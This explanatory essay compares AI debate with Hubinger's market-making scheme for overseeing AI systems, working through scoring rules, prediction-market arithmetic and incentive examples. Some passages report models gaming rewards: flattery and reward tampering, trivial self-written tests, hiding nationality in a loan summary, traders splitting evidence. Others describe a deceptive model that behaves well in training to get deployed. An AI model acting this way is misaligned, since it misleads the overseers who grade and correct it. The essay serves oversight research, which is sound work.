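# Does AI debate's win-lose verdict discard partial evidence? Debate compared with market-style, probability-based oversight

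## How debate and market making use a judge's belief

In AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems, two models argue for competing answers and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. In market making, a later variant, one model estimates the probability that the judge will eventually accept an answer, and revises that estimate as another model argues. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Competition to Coordination* that debate's win-lose outcomes "may discard valuable partial information" that a probability revised during the argument keeps. Whether they are right depends on how each method uses the judge's belief.

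### Why the judge is the weaker party

Developers steer language models largely by feedback. People, or models standing in for them, rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward high ratings. This works only while the ratings track quality. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed debate, described how ratings stop tracking quality as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't demonstrate others, such as making an oddly jointed robot do a backflip, but they can see whether the robot managed it. On still harder tasks, they can't judge an answer even when it comes with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot unaided.

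Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. Supervisors may miss some wrong answers, and models may also learn to exploit inaccurate feedback. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points to evidence that models which learn simple exploits, such as flattery, can go on to more serious ones, such as altering their own reward.

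To study debate today, experimenters have to create a measurable gap between judge and debater. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models in place of human judges, and on reading tasks they also hid the source article from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used only a difference in ability. In one pairing, the debater solved 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles by itself, while the judge solved 12.5%.

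Even a weak judge starts with some opinion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that accuracy after a debate may therefore reflect what the judge already believed and not any effect of the debate. In one of its comparisons, two judges started with similar accuracy but changed in opposite directions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though a drop of that size could be chance (p = 0.068).

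### The debate game

In its simplest form the game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each trains to maximize its probability of winning.

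"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a choice of vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, which favors Alaska until Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never gets a full list of considerations, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, and the case for Hawaii. The debaters follow a single line of argument, and the hope is that strong opponents will pick the one that decides the question.

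That hope rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, they expect well-trained debaters to reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, in which both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical question. Their proof covers an idealized version of debate in which the judge is a fast algorithm. With optimal play, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than what the judge could solve or check alone.

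After training, the developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer without holding the debate, since training should already have made a defensible answer the best opening move. Irving and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict the human's decision and letting it judge most of the training debates.

In the experiment in "AI safety via debate", the judge was a small neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. An honest debater and a liar, who could both see the whole image, committed to different digits and took turns revealing one pixel each, six in all. The network scored every digit, and the debater whose digit scored higher won, whether the lead was narrow or wide. On randomly chosen pixels, the network named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar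 could try all nine wrong digits and keep the best result. Verbal debate in its basic form also ignores the size of the lead. A judge who finishes at 0.55 for Alaska gives the same verdict as one who finishes at 0.95, and the winner gets the same reward.

Researchers test whether having an opponent in a debate helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces this baseline to work by Michael and colleagues in 2023, who found that human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In the usual version, the experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat this kind of consultancy on every task they tried, but they warned that it is an easy baseline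 to beat because of those forced errors. Open consultancy, where the model picks the answer it defends, is a fairer baseline. They also compared debate with letting the judge answer without help. Debate clearly did better when the debaters could quote an article that the judge could not see, but its advantage was small or absent on other tasks.

### Discussion without a judge

A good deal of the research called "debate" has no judge. Much of it follows *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a language model each answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and the process repeats. In one example, two copies count the gems in a treasure chest and get 225 and 595. After reading both solutions, the copy that answered 225 changes its answer to 560, and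 a round later it changes it again to 595, the correct answer.

On an arithmetic test, a single copy scored 67.0%, a majority vote among copies scored 69.0%, and three copies scored 81.8% after two rounds of exchange. This procedure is better called multi-agent discussion than debate, because nobody wins or loses, no weaker party has to decide, and it uses only prompts, with no training. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) also distinguishes debaters who compete to convince a judge from agents who seek consensus.

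Formal debate and ordinary discussion among models are both called "debate", so results about one can be mistaken for evidence about the other. *TRACE* (2026) observes that the theoretical guarantees for debate hold for formal protocols with optimal play and a specified judge, and do not extend to ordinary discussion among models. Experimental results need the same care. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compares a market with "debate", but the debate it tests is the procedure of Du and colleagues, so the comparison is not evidence about a judge's verdict, whichever method does better.

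### Market making

Evan Hubinger proposed market making in 2020, in *AI safety via market making*, as a descendant of debate. It needs two models and a human judge. One model, the market maker, states a probability, which serves as the price. The other, the trader, argues to move it. For a yes-or-no question, training runs as follows:

1. The market maker reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts how probable the judge will think "yes" is at the end.
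2. The trader, which can query the market maker, writes the argument that it expects to shift this prediction the most, in either direction.
3. The market maker reads the new argument and states a new price.
4. The cycle repeats until the price stops moving or the rounds run out.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.
6. The market maker trains on that final probability, taking a penalty at every step where its price missed it. The trader earns a reward for each shift it caused.

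Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the market maker starts with a probability of 0.50. The trader cites a successful load test, which raises the probability to 0.80. The trader can now move it furthest by lowering it, so it points out that the test used a different grade of steel, and the probability drops to 0.45. Another argument raises it to 0.60, and the trader can't think of anything that would move it again. The judge reads all the arguments and also ends at 0.60. In a debate, two debaters would have split these arguments between them, but a single trader makes them all because it has no position to defend and is rewarded for moving the probability in either direction.

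The market maker's penalty can take the form −h·log(p) − (1−h)·log(1−p), where p is the price at a given step and h is the judge's final probability. If h is 0.60, the penalty is 0.693 for the opening price of 0.50 and 0.778 for the temporary rise to 0.80. It is lowest, at 0.673, when the price is exactly 0.60. Training on many questions therefore pushes the market maker to open near the judge's final probability, before it has seen any argument. The scheme is designed to produce this behavior, because after training the developer discards the trader and uses the market maker to answer questions. The market maker should then predict what the judge would think after hearing everything relevant. Its user gets a probability, rather than the answer a debate-trained model would give.

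Hubinger motivates the trader's reward by analogy with a speculator who has a small budget B and can take actions that change the chance of an event. In the market, a share that pays $1 if the event happens costs p. If an action would raise the true chance to r, the speculator buys B/p shares beforehand and expects to make B(r − p)/p. If it would lower the chance to r, the speculator bets against the event and expects to make B(p − r)/(1 − p). Either way, the speculator does best by moving the chance far from p. With $10 and a price of 0.50, for example, the speculator expects to make $4 by moving the chance to either 0.70 or 0.30. In market making, the trader takes the speculator's role, with arguments as its actions and the judge's final belief in place of the event's chance. A price that no longer moves then suggests that no available argument would shift the judge much.

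The reasoning requires a myopic trader, meaning one that cares only about the current step. A myopic trader puts everything that helps into a single argument, whereas one that planned ahead could split its evidence into small pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage because he expects it to be easier to check that a model doesn't plan over multiple steps than to check how far ahead it plans.

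Nobody implemented market making for some years after it was proposed. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues listed both debate and market making among techniques not yet proven in practice. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version of market making that left out the training steps, and Gho and colleagues tested a simplified version in 2025.

### What the price settles on

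The market vocabulary can be misleading. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if some event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. The operator pays shareholders according to the actual outcome, so a trader who pushed the price the wrong way loses money even if many people found the reasoning persuasive.

In market making, the price settles on the judge's final belief. If clever but false arguments leave the judge at 0.90 on a false statement, 0.90 was a perfect forecast, and training will reinforce it. An early commenter on Hubinger's post worried that the judge may stop changing their mind at a wrong answer. Hubinger grants that market making, like debate, could have equilibria in which people find false arguments more convincing than true ones. His partial remedy is to let the trader question earlier versions of itself and inspect their workings,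 so that it can earn reward by exposing their lies.

A debate verdict has the same limitation, since the reward again comes from the judge. In both methods, the truth can influence training only through the judge, so a price is no more directly tied to the facts than a verdict is, though it may have other advantages. Bowman and colleagues observe that both methods sometimes give a model reason to present misleading arguments, by design, to draw out the strongest case on a question.

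### Scoring a probability

Counting correct answers treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, because both are above one half. Forecasters use scoring rules to grade the probability itself. The useful rules are proper, meaning that a person can get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Some sensible-looking rules don't qualify. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim is 70% likely to be true, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Stating 0.70 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the penalty is the squared distance instead, stating 0.70 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible, while stating 1 still gives 0.30.

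The average of these squared distances over many claims is the Brier score. It runs from 0 (best) to 1, and a forecaster who always says 0.50 gets 0.25. (Brier's original version was twice as large; *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that halving it is now common.) The other standard rule is the log score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily. A forecaster who is certain and wrong receives an infinite penalty, which *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes as a practical drawback.

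Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a probability of 0.70 are true, and likewise for other probabilities. If half the claims in a set are true, a forecaster who says 0.50 every time is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about which ones are true. A forecaster who says 0.90 or 0.10 and is right nine times in ten is equally well calibrated but far more useful. The second forecaster's Brier score is 0.09, which is better than the first's 0.25.

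The Brier score shows how much it matters whether a market maker's predictions are scored against the judge's final belief or against the facts. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and after hearing the arguments the judge gives every claim a 0.80 probability of being true. A market maker that predicts 0.80 for each claim has predicted the judge perfectly. Scored against the facts, it gets a Brier score of 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 0.50 each time.

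### A worked trade

Prediction markets with few participants often use an automated market maker, a formula that quotes a price for every trade. The usual choice is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, set out how it works. Each possible outcome i has a share that pays $1 if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Let q be the list of how many shares of each outcome traders hold. The rule then keeps a running total, the cost function:

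C(q) = b · log(sum of exp(q_i/b))

The logarithm is natural, and the operator picks the constant b. A trade that changes the holdings from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of exp(q_j/b) over all outcomes j, so the prices always add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities.

In a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and no shares sold, both prices are 0.50 and the cost function C is 100 · log 2, or 69.3. If a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100 · log(exp(0.5) + 1), or 97.4, so the trader pays 28.1. The price of "yes" rises to 0.62. The price climbs during the purchase, so the first 25 shares cost 13.3 and the next 25 cost 14.8. If the answer is yes, the shares pay $50 and the trader makes 21.9; otherwise the trader loses the 28.1. A larger b makes the price harder to move. With b = 200, the same shift to 0.62 would take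 100 shares and cost 56.2.

The trader's profit is also the difference between two log scores. It equals b times the logarithm of the new price over the old one, for whichever outcome occurs: 100 · log(0.622/0.50) is 21.9, and 100 · log(0.378/0.50) is −28.1. Since the log score is proper, a trader who thinks only about the current trade and does not mind risk does best by moving the price to their own probability and stopping there. For a trader who believes "yes" to be 62% likely, the choices look like this:

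| Price at which the trader stops | "Yes" shares bought | Cost | Profit if yes | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20.1 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.62 | 50.0 | 28.1 | 21.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | −5.7 |

The operator funds these expected profits, in effect paying traders for information. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the operator's loss as b times the logarithm of the true outcome's closing price divided by its opening price, regardless of the number of trades in between. In the example, the loss can never exceed 69.3, which the operator loses if traders push the price of the true answer all the way to 1.

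In an LMSR market, the proper scoring rule applies to the traders' opinions, and the market maker is only a formula. In Hubinger's scheme, the market maker is a trained model, and the proper scoring rule applies to its forecast instead. The trader's reward depends only on how far that forecast moves, so an argument that moves it away from the truth is rewarded as much as one that moves it equally far toward the truth, provided the market maker predicts that the judge will believe the argument.

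## The case that a win-lose verdict loses evidence

Gho and colleagues suggest, as one explanation of their results, that win-lose outcomes lose partial information, but they don't measure this loss. Their claim is plausible, but it covers three separate problems. A judge who leans slightly toward an answer may report only the winner. Training may then reward debaters based only on who won, not on how far the judge leaned. And debaters who expect such a reward may choose arguments that win over arguments that inform the judge. Asking the judge to report the lean as a number would fix the first problem and a graded reward would fix the second, but neither can recover evidence that no debater mentioned.

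### What the judge's report leaves out

Suppose a judge hears debates on many yes-or-no questions and starts each one at a probability of 0.50 for "yes." The judge ends at 0.95, 0.60, 0.40 or 0.05, equally often, and is well calibrated, so "yes" is correct in 95% of the cases that end at 0.95, and so on. The verdict is "yes" when the judge ends at 0.95 or 0.60, and "no" otherwise. Someone who sees only the verdict but knows the judge's record can infer that a "yes" is right 77.5% of the time, the average of 95% and 60%.

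| Judge's probability of "yes" | Verdict | Probability inferred from the verdict | Expected squared error, judge's probability | Expected squared error, inferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.775 | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.775 | 0.240 | 0.271 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.271 |
| 0.05 | No | 0.225 | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| Average | | | 0.144 | 0.174 |

In the last row, the Brier score is 0.03 worse for the reader of the verdict. A reader who took each verdict at face value, as a probability of 1 or 0, would score 0.225, not much better than the 0.25 for always saying 0.50.

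The loss can also be measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a question that starts at even odds. A probability p leaves −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) bits of uncertainty. That is 0.29 bits when p is 0.95 or 0.05, and 0.97 bits when p is 0.60 or 0.40. The average is 0.63, so the judge's probability provides the other 0.37 bits. A reader who sees only the verdict infers a probability of 0.775, which leaves 0.77 bits of uncertainty, so the verdict provides 0.23. The reader therefore misses about 38% of what the judge learned from the debate.

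An experiment that only counts correct answers can't detect this loss, because rounding the judge's probabilities to the nearer answer gives the same answers as the verdicts, with 77.5% correct either way. Gho and colleagues counted correct answers on two-option questions, so if market making got more of them right, rounding a judge's final belief can't be the reason.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides direct evidence that a model's most likely judgment leaves out useful information. Language models evaluated pairs of responses that people had already compared. The study took each judgment either as the model's most likely rating or as the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons between the two methods. When GPT-4o rated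 responses from 1 to 9 without writing out its reasoning, averaging raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% and lowered its mean squared error from 0.118 to 0.102.

Accuracy could improve here because the ratings allowed ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the averages picked the better response 72% of the time. A single debate verdict can't be a tie, so this gain doesn't apply to it. In the setting closest to a debate, the judge picked the better of two responses twice, with their order swapped the second time. Opposite verdicts cancel out, but averaging the probabilities still favors the response the judge preferred more strongly. When the judges wrote out their reasoning, averaging raised accuracy from 68.9% to 74.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only from 88.4% to 88.6% for GPT-4o.

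Written reasoning makes it hard to read the judge's probability off the model's output. Wang and colleagues found that it narrowed the spread of ratings, for GPT-4o from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of model judges that could also answer that the evidence conflicts, found almost no spread left. Across 279 responses, the model's probability for the verdict it printed was never below 0.99998, because the verdict only repeated a conclusion already stated in the written reasoning. A judge that leans 60% toward "yes" might conclude "yes" in its reasoning and then print the word with near certainty. In such a case the verdict discards nothing that the output probability would have kept, and an experimenter who wants the 0.60 has to get it some other way.

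### When the missing confidence matters

Someone who will act on whichever answer is more likely needs only the verdict. But suppose acting on a wrong "yes" loses nine times as much as acting on a right one gains, so acting is worthwhile only when the probability of "yes" is above 0.9. Over 100 questions, a user who sees the judge's probabilities acts on the 25 that end at 0.95 and gains 12.5 units. A user who sees only verdicts can't tell which 25 those are, and can either act on all 50 "yes" answers and lose 62.5 units, or never act and gain nothing.

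The same problem arises when people can check only some of the answers. If a judge accepts 100 answers, half at a probability of 0.95 and half at 0.60, a reviewer who checks 20 from the less certain half will find eight errors on average, while one who checks 20 at random will find 4.5. Gulati and Wunder (2026) study this kind of limited review in *Auditing the Judge* and call the yes-or-no verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the model's underlying score. They point out that the scores don't have to be calibrated, because the reviewer needs only their order.

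Their experiments also show that a probability can lose evidence, though it keeps more than a verdict does. They compared the judge's probability of "yes" with a probe, a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations to predict whether an answer was correct. When there was time to review 5% of the answers, the probe caught more errors than the probability did in all six combinations of model and dataset, with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. The probe had the advantage of labeled training answers, and it did worse when the researchers moved it to a different dataset and setup. Still, the judge's activations held useful evidence that its probability left out.

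Losing the judge's confidence does the most damage when someone combines several reports. Suppose three judges consider the same yes-or-no question, each starting from a 0.50 probability of "yes" and seeing independent evidence, and they end at 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05. A majority vote gives "yes." Combining the probabilities instead means adding their log-odds, where the log-odds of p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). The two mild reports contribute 0.41 each and the strong one contributes −2.94. The total is −2.13, or a probability of 0.11, so the majority's answer is about eight times more likely to be wrong than right.

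The loss does reduce accuracy when three judges' verdicts are combined. If all three behave like the judge in the table, majority voting is right 87.1% of the time and adding log-odds is right 92.1% of the time. The two methods disagree only when one confident judge faces two hesitant ones, which happens on about 6% of questions, and the confident judge is usually right. The gain depends on the judges having independent evidence. If all three had read the same transcript, adding their log-odds would count the same evidence more than once. Weighted voting could also recover some of what a simple majority loses.

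### Rewarding a narrow win like a decisive one

The losses described so far come from the judge's report and would occur even if the debaters could not learn. Training on the verdict raises a separate problem. Elasky and colleagues intend their judge's label of "correct" or "incorrect" to serve as a training reward. They note that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

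In the running example, a win-lose verdict gives the same reward for a finish at 0.60 as for one at 0.95. Of 100 winners, 50 win narrowly and 50 decisively, and on average 20 of the narrow winners and 2.5 of the decisive ones have argued for the wrong answer, so 22.5% of the reward goes to wrong answers. If the winner's reward were instead the distance between the judge's probability and 0.50, which is 0.10 for a narrow win and 0.45 for a decisive one, that share would fall to 11.4%. The judge's probabilities are the same under both schemes, but the second makes training rely less on the cases where the judge was nearly guessing. Averaging repeated verdicts also produces a graded reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight votes.

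A prize for winning can lead forecasters to misreport their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters in a contest where only the better score wins. One believes an event is 80% likely, and the other believes it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only when the event fails to happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a probability above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The contest rewards exaggeration even though the scoring rule is proper. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

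Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule can always make honesty the uniquely best policy. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but she can only win or lose, so some changes to her report can't affect her chances. They also design a lottery that does reward honesty, in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning the single prize. A win-lose prize can therefore be compatible with honest reporting, and the trouble in the basketball contest came from guaranteeing the prizes to the top scorers.

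The comparison with debate is loose, because debaters don't state probabilities that are later scored against the facts. But a debate verdict also doesn't depend on the margin. If the judge picks the likelier answer, an argument that raises the judge's probability for a debater's answer from 0.40 to 0.60 turns a loss into a win, while one that raises it from 0.60 to 0.95 leaves the result unchanged, even though it shifts the judge's belief further.

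### Choosing arguments that win

Ignoring margins can also affect what debaters say. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a one-sided version of this problem. In its example, a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty and convicts if the probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. A perfect investigation would convict only the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. A less accurate one could incriminate all 30 of them and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result would then make guilt exactly 50% likely, so a judge who reasons correctly would convict all 60.

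An advocate for "yes" who controlled the evidence in the running example could do something similar by making the cases that would have led the judge to 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40 look the same. The judge would then end at their average, 0.65, in all three, and would say "yes" in 75% of cases, up from 50%. Accuracy would drop from 77.5% to 72.5%. The judge's probability would carry only 0.23 bits of information. Asking for that probability would recover nothing beyond the verdict, because the judge would have only two possible beliefs, each with a different verdict.

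Debate can counter the prosecutor by letting the defense investigate too. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, analyze persuaders with exactly opposed interests who can each run independent investigations. When there are two possible truths, every equilibrium fully reveals the truth as long as at least one persuader's preferences are nontrivial, which roughly means that what the judge learns can change that persuader's expected payoff. Debaters who care only about winning meet this condition. In this model, a reward equal to the judge's probability might work less well than a win-lose verdict. A rational judge's future beliefs average out to the present belief, so a debater choosing an investigation in advance would expect the same reward from all of them and have no reason to prefer an informative one.

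This result considerably weakens the idea that win-lose rewards make debaters conceal evidence. But it assumes that each side can investigate anything, and real debates have a limited number of statements. Suppose the judge's probability of "yes" is 0.60 and the debater for "no" has one statement left. A sound but modest point would lower that probability to 0.52. A dubious argument has a 20% chance of lowering it to 0.40 and an 80% chance of raising it to 0.65. The sound point is sure to lose because the judge would still favor "yes," so a debater who cares only about winning tries the dubious argument. If the reward were the judge's final probability of "no," the sound point would earn 0.48 and the dubious argument 0.40 on average. In this example, the win-lose reward keeps partial evidence out of the debate, but how often trained debaters face such choices is an empirical question.

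A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the exchange was harmless. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that an oversight method can produce the right verdict from accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys or how framing affects the interpretation of true evidence. A judge who gives a probability after reading the same transcript would face the same problem.

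### Crediting each argument for the shift it causes

Recording a price after every argument also shows how much each one moved it. If the price goes from 0.50 to 0.60 and then to 0.95, the first argument gets credit for 0.10 and the second for 0.35. A final verdict records only that the "yes" side won, so it takes many debates' worth of training to identify which statements helped. An argument that merely repeats an earlier one should leave the price unchanged and get no credit.

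The idea of paying for changes of belief is older than market making. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace considers a listener who wants to learn from an informant with a lot of evidence. The informant can't fake evidence but can choose which evidence to show. Grace proposes paying the informant each time the listener's mind changes. An informant who stopped at the wrong conclusion would miss a payment, because the remaining evidence would change the listener's mind again.

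Grace's scheme rewards changes between two conclusions, so a provisional yes-or-no verdict after each argument would be enough to run it. A market price also gives credit for changes in probability that leave the conclusion the same. Evidence that takes the listener from 0.40 to 0.05 would earn a trader 0.35, but it earns nothing in Grace's scheme because the conclusion was already "no."

This kind of credit can go to a false argument, and it depends on the order of the arguments. If two facts settle a question only in combination, the one stated second earns the whole reward. A myopic trader would have no reason to make one statement in preparation for another, but a debater who is rewarded at the end can do so.

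### The argument for short-sighted traders

In Grace's scheme, an informant who plans ahead can profit by splitting the evidence. Market making has the same weakness, which is why it depends on a myopic trader. Hubinger recounts in *AI safety via market making* that Paul Christiano gave up on the scheme for that reason.

The running example shows how much a trader can gain by splitting evidence. Suppose a trader has evidence for "yes" that would move the price from 0.50 to 0.95, and evidence for "no" that would then bring it back to 0.60. If the market maker doesn't anticipate any of this, presenting all the "yes" evidence and then all the "no" evidence earns 0.45 plus 0.35, or 0.80. A trader that planned ahead could split each body of evidence in half and alternate between them. The price would go to 0.81, 0.55, 0.84 and finally 0.60, earning a total of 1.11 from the same evidence. A myopic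 trader doesn't do this, because presenting all the "yes" evidence earns 0.45 immediately, while presenting half of it earns only 0.31.

Hubinger wants myopia mainly to guard against deception. A debater has to plan across a whole debate, so its developers need to be sure that its planning stops when the debate ends. A debater that also cared about later debates might behave well in training so that its developers deploy it, and then pursue other aims. In market making, any planning across steps would already be a warning sign. Hubinger doesn't assume that rewarding each step separately is enough to produce a myopic model, so he proposes additional checks, including having the market maker help oversee both itself and the trader.

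A commenter on the post challenged the argument with a coin game. The judge has to estimate how many of a large number of coins landed heads, but can look at only one coin at a time. The estimate counts half a head for every coin the judge hasn't seen, so each coin the trader reveals shifts it by half. If the market maker learns to predict the true total from the start, nothing the trader reveals will move the prediction, and the trader earns nothing. A trader that sometimes revealed a coin and sometimes stayed silent would keep the market maker uncertain and earn a reward at every step. Hubinger replied that such a trader isn't myopic in his sense, because it accounts for how its own habits affect the market maker's predictions. A properly myopic trader treats the market maker as fixed. The commenter then asked how anyone would train that kind of trader, and Hubinger conceded that it was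 still quite unclear whether his proposed checks would work.

Later experiments give the general idea some support. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks with a version in which each step learned only from its own reward. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that made the second step easy to pass. With step-by-step training, it got a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests. In another task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality before deciding on the loan. It learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary under ordinary training, but not under step-by-step training.

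Two findings by Farquhar and colleagues are less encouraging for market making. Step-by-step training doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step, such as a single misleading argument that moves the price. The exploits also came back when they scored the loan summary by the outcome of a decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. They conclude that the reward for a step should reflect whether the step looks sensible to an overseer, not what happens afterward. A trader's reward falls somewhere in between, because it comes from the forecast of a market maker that is trained to predict the beliefs judges end up with. No one has tested whether this reward works more like an overseer's approval or like a reward based on outcomes.

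Gho and colleagues cite myopia as an advantage of market making, but their experiment involved no training. They prompted the trader to write one sentence that would move the prediction as far as possible, so no reward encouraged or discouraged planning.

The myopia argument also doesn't depend on the verdict, because it concerns when the reward arrives. A developer could reward debaters after each statement too, by asking the judge for a probability and scoring each side on how far the probability moved in its favor.

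## The case that debate can keep the judge's probability

A judge can end a debate by stating a probability instead of naming a winner, and the debaters' reward can depend on that probability. The loss of partial evidence that Gho and colleagues describe would then come from one way of running debate, and a developer could avoid it without switching to a market. Experimenters have asked judges for probabilities since at least 2023, and two research groups have trained debaters on rewards that reflect how strongly the judge favored one side.

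### Uncertainty in the original proposal

A win-lose verdict can express uncertainty if one of the competing answers expresses it. Irving and colleagues expected some questions in their 2018 game to be too hard to answer, and they wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. In their vacation example, Alice could claim that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If he fails, Alice wins, and the user learns that the question is open.

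It is hard to decide how readily to reward debaters for admitting ignorance. If admitting ignorance always won, debate would be useless, but developers would at least notice. They might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent couldn't prove it.

Irving and colleagues also considered arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. In their game, a debater can win by refuting a single point, which is unfair to such arguments because each piece is easy to attack. They suggested requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. For example, a debater who called a bridge's load test weak evidence would lose nothing if the opponent showed that the test used different steel. Irving and colleagues wanted experiments before relying on this, since people often find probabilistic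 arguments hard to judge. In prover-estimator debate, a later variant, one debater assigns probabilities to the other's claims.

### Judges who state probabilities

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had the judge give each of two answers a probability at the start of the debate and update it every round, where both debaters could see it. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. The judge chose when to end the debate.

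If p is the final probability of the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score was:

log₂(p) − 0.05t

The first term is the log score, and the second discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story. Each debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Debaters had no length penalty, because a penalty would have encouraged those who expected to lose to lose quickly.

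Under these rules, the margin of victory affects both debaters' scores. When the judge finishes at 0.60, the winner scores −0.74 and the loser −1.32. At 0.95, they score −0.07 and −4.32. The rules also change which option is better in the previous section's example, where a debater with one statement left could make a sound point or a dubious argument. Only the dubious argument could win a verdict, but under these rules it scores −1.36 on average, which is worse than the sound point's −1.06.

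The log score creates a different problem, however, because the debaters' combined score falls as the judge becomes more confident. It is −2 when the judge finishes at 0.50 and −4.40 at 0.95. Suppose a debater has evidence that is equally likely to move the judge from 0.50 to 0.95 or to 0.05. The debater would score −2.20 on average by presenting it and −1 by withholding it. This penalty probably mattered little in the experiment, because the debaters had read the story and could usually tell which side a quotation would help. Rewarding each debater with the judge's probability for their side would remove it, since the two rewards would always add up to 1.

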